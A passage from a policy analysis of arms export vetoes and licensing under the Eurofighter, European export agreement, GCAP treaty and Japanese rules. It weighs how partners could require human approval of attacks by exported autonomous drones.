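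The Turkish case was shorter. Turkey wanted 40 Eurofighters, and Berlin stopped the sale in March 2025 after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, according to Adnkronos' *Turkey* (2025). Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) attributes the block to Turkey's tensions with Greece, while AFP's *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025) mentions Turkey's quarrel with Germany over the war in Gaza. All three may have played a part. Germany's federal security council, which approves arms exports, meets behind closed doors, according to Reuters' *Germany OKs Eurofighter delivery to Turkey, Spiegel reports* (2025).

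On 23 July 2025 Germany announced its approval, and Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement the same day. By December the British government's *Boost for defence businesses and European cooperation* was listing Turkey among Britain's "huge export deals".

In both cases, Germany objected to what the buyer's government was doing, and later changed its mind. None of the reported reasons concerned the aircraft's software or what its pilots had to decide. A fighter may stay in service for forty years, and the buyer's government and rules may change several times in that period. A partner can veto a delivery, but once the aircraft have arrived, it can only withhold parts, updates and other support.

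### How partners have tried to limit vetoes

In the Debré-Schmidt agreement of 1971, France and Germany first tried to give up their vetoes over each other's exports of joint weapons. They continued to block such exports, according to *UK's accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

France and Germany agreed on new arms export rules in Toulouse in October 2019. Mediapart's *France and Germany agree new rules disputed arms exports* explains that Germany had stopped arms sales to Saudi Arabia while France continued them, which gave Berlin an effective veto over exports of any weapon the two had built together. They signed a revised version with Spain in September 2021. It took effect in June 2022, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Italy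 and Japan are not parties to the agreement.

The first article of the *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, published by the UK government in 2025, covers weapons from joint government programmes. The seller must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations begin. A partner may object only in exceptional situations, when the export would compromise its "direct interests or its national security". It must object within two months. The governments then hold high-level consultations, and the objecting country must try to propose alternatives.

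The agreement narrows the veto but does not abolish it, because no court or arbitrator decides whether an interest is direct. The Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report* says that the British government expects objections to become less likely, and that British officials will continue to judge each licence application against national criteria.

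A partner might struggle to justify an objection about human control under these terms. If Germany objected to a buyer's plan to let drones attack without a person approving each attack, it would have to explain how the plan threatened German security. Its case would be stronger if it could show a clear risk of unlawful attacks, because the agreement leaves its members' international obligations in place. An objection based only on a national policy stricter than the law would be weaker.

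The agreement also has a 20 per cent rule for parts that a company supplies outside a joint programme or a recognised industrial partnership. If one country's parts make up no more than 20 per cent of the finished system's value, its government must license them without delay, with the same exception for direct interests and national security. The rule does not apply to bombs or missiles, or to engines and complete airframes for crewed combat aircraft. The exclusions do not mention software, or engines and airframes for drones.

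Suppose a British company, working outside GCAP, builds a €20 million drone that contains German target-recognition software worth €1.5 million and a German radio worth €2 million. The German share is 17.5 per cent, so Berlin would normally have to grant a licence for the parts, wherever Britain sold the drone. Yet the software determines which vehicles the pilot sees as possible targets, and the pilot relies on the radio to see a picture of them. The rule is based on the price of the parts, which can be a poor guide to their effect on human control.

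Under the 20 per cent rule, Germany would also lose one of the usual ways to attach a condition, because it could not demand a promise from the buyer about the use of the German parts. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, companies instead provide an "Integration Certificate" that describes the goods, their value and the final user. German officials would know which air force was getting the software, but they would have no undertaking about how that air force would supervise it.

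In 2025, the FCAS partners were still looking for a licensing process that would keep national vetoes but spare foreign buyers last-minute surprises, according to Defense-Aerospace. The joint fighter project ended before they had an aircraft to export.

### What GCAP's treaty and Japan's rules allow

Under Article 50 of the GCAP treaty, each member must support another's wish to export "to the maximum extent possible", subject to its legal obligations, regulations and direct national security interests. If a member has concerns about a buyer, the governments must start high-level consultations "without undue delay". The treaty sets no deadline for ending the consultations and has no rule on whether the sale can go ahead if they fail.

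In the Lords debate on the treaty in July 2024, Baroness Smith of Newnham asked how Article 50 would work if one member banned arms exports to the country concerned. The minister's reply did not address the question (Parallel Parliament). Article 51 requires a common export mechanism, which may provide the answer, but the treaty leaves the mechanism's details to a further arrangement between the governments.

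Article 50 covers "items and information" that GCAP generates, which would include its software. The article might not cover a recogniser that a British company had developed separately, even if GCAP drones used it. Britain could then sell the recogniser for another country's drone without the consultations that a GCAP export would require.

Until April 2026, Japan generally limited exports of finished military equipment to items for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. In March 2024 the government made an exception that allowed it to export the GCAP fighter to countries outside the programme, on three conditions. The buyer must have a defence equipment transfer agreement with Japan, it must not be a country where fighting is under way in an armed conflict, and the Japanese cabinet must approve the sale.

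On 21 April 2026 Japan began allowing exports of finished weapons in general but kept its special conditions for GCAP. The new rules, summarised in the Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026), are stricter for GCAP than for most other weapons. Japan may make an exception and send a destroyer to a country at war if Japan's own security requires it, but it allows no such exception for finished GCAP products.

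The review lists 17 countries with transfer agreements, including Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates. In April, the list did not include Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the buyers in the two Eurofighter disputes, or Canada, which has since become a GCAP observer. Under these rules, all three would need agreements with Japan before they could buy the aircraft.

The transfer agreements oblige a buyer to use Japanese weapons consistently with the United Nations Charter. This restricts when a buyer may use force, so a buyer defending itself against an invasion could comply even if its drones chose all their own targets. The Government of Japan's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2026) also provides for inspections after delivery. The Government of Japan's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) requires buyers,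 in principle, to get Japan's consent before they pass weapons on or use them for a different purpose.

The ban on sales to countries at war has a gap too. Japanese officials check for fighting when they consider the export, but a buyer at peace in 2037 may be at war in 2040. The ban covers finished products and the rules for parts have no equivalent, so Japan could keep supplying spares during the war, although it would not have to.

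The Japanese limits may not last. The government may revise its principles again by the end of 2026 and add a provision on research and development intended for export, according to a newspaper report cited in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Such a provision could encourage engineers to plan an export version of the drones from the start.

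### American parts and missile controls

The United States can block a sale even though it belongs to neither agreement. Under its arms regulations, anyone re-exporting a part on the American munitions list normally needs the State Department's consent, however small the part's share of the finished aircraft. In 2018 American objections to one component held up a French sale of Scalp cruise missiles to Egypt. *Notice to Exporters 2025/32* (2025), a note from the consultancy Strong & Herd, explains that American officials may consider the value of the American content for less sensitive goods.

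An American engine part or chip could therefore give the US government a say in the export of a drone, even if Britain, Italy and Japan had already agreed its rules on human control. American officials could ask for a condition none of the partners wanted, or approve a buyer that worried one of them. Even with American approval, a sale would still need the partners' consent.

Drones also fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose 35 members include all six partner countries. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They are more lenient with drones that have the same range but a smaller payload. Crewed aircraft are exempt, so partners might find it easier to export the fighter than a heavy drone designed to escort it. Each government makes the final decision on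 its own exports, and in 2025 the United States said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft.

These missile controls do not depend on who approves an attack. A drone that carried 400 kilograms and chose its own targets would face a weaker presumption against export than one that carried 600 kilograms and needed a pilot's approval for every shot.

### Are exports an issue in Germany's talks?

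No public account of Germany's talks with the GCAP members appears to name exports as a point of dispute. The objections Satam reports concern Germany's industrial role. Euronews' *Kampfjet-Projekt GCAP* (2026) covers whether Italy would give Germany a place in the development work.

Exports are still likely to come up in private. Britain and Italy remember the Eurofighter disputes, and Germany, as a fourth member, would bring a fourth set of national export licences. Before they divide the factory work, the existing members have good reason to ask Germany how it would use its veto, because afterwards they would depend on German parts.

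If Germany joined GCAP, its deadline for objecting to an export would depend on which partner was selling. Germany would have two months to object to a British sale because both countries belong to the European export agreement. It would have no fixed deadline for an Italian or Japanese sale because only the GCAP treaty would apply. The four governments could remove this difference by writing one deadline into their common export mechanism. They could also specify there whether a buyer's rules on human control are a legitimate ground for objection.

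### Can a licence include a rule on human control?

In principle, a licence or sales contract can include a rule on human control. Governments already attach conditions on resale, storage and use. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, an exporting state must consider measures that would reduce the risk of misuse, and a requirement for human approval could be one of them. Under a 2015 export policy, the United States asked buyers of its military drones to promise lawful use and, where appropriate, to train operators to avoid unintended harm. These terms come fairly close to a rule on human control, but they do not specify what a person must decide.

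The European agreement, the GCAP treaty and Japan's guidelines contain no condition on autonomy, and the published accounts of the Eurofighter sales mention none. No licence or contract with such a condition has been found, but governments rarely publish individual licences, so one may exist.

A partner that wanted a condition could use four means:

| Means | What the seller relies on | How it could fail |
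|---|---|---|
| Export version without the function | The code is absent from the drone | The buyer adds a module of its own |
| Locked settings | The buyer cannot change the profile | Someone breaks the lock, or the seller opens it |
| End-use promise | The buyer keeps its word | Nobody can prove a breach |
| Control over updates | The buyer needs the seller's help | The drone keeps flying on its old software |

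Suppose the buyer of the twelve British drones is at war in 2042. The contract requires a person to approve every attack, but jamming often cuts the radio link. The buyer's commanders want the drones to continue attacking without approval.

Leaving the function out of the export version is probably the most reliable of the four means, because the commanders could not simply switch it on. But an open architecture is meant to make new modules easy to add, and a company in another country might supply one. The contract would have to bar outside software from connecting to the weapon, and a buyer with its own electronics industry may refuse that condition.

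Testing a separate version also costs money. If a fifth air force flew in formation with the four partners, the sixteen sets of tests counted earlier would rise to 25. It would add only one more set if it flew only with its own aircraft.

Locked settings are cheaper because the buyer's drones carry the same code as everyone else's. The buyer might try to replace the locked computer, but the seller may be the greater risk. Britain, as the seller, might unlock the function itself if it supported the buyer in the war or hoped for another order. To guard against this, the partners could require a second government to digitally sign any export profile with looser settings. The buyer would then depend on two foreign governments during a war, and it might prefer a competitor's drone for that reason alone.

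A lock also cannot ensure that human approval is meaningful. The buyer could assign one tired officer to approve attacks by all twelve drones, and the software would still record a human decision each time.

An end-use promise can cover people as well as software. It could limit how many drones one officer supervises, require training and name the rank that may approve attacks near towns. Such terms are hard to verify. Wreckage may show which weapon struck a bus, but not whether anyone looked at the drone's picture of the target before firing. The drone could keep a protected record of each picture and approval for inspectors to read, but few governments at war would willingly hand it over, because it would also reveal where and how their forces fight.

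The seller can respond to a breach through its control over updates, but this is slow and rather dangerous. If Britain stopped sending updates, the buyer's drones would keep any settings that the buyer had loosened while their recognition software went out of date, which could make the buyer's attacks more dangerous for civilians. If Britain instead sent an update that restored the approval requirement, the buyer could decline to install it.

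Even an honest buyer may receive a drone whose image-recognition software works badly in the buyer's territory, because the partners will have trained it for the places where they expect to fight. If the training pictures are secret, the buyer cannot check them. The contract should therefore require tests in the buyer's conditions before delivery and allow retraining if the results are poor.

The partners would do best to combine several safeguards, matching each to a particular concern. They could leave out any function that one of them considers unacceptable in a buyer's hands, lock the settings they may want to relax for a trusted ally, and rely on contractual promises for staffing and training. They could also agree now that every exported drone will require human approval for each target unless all the partners agree to a looser rule. Some buyers would go elsewhere, and the exporting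 company would object. But the partners can relax a limit after delivery much more easily than they can impose a new one on an air force that already owns the drones.
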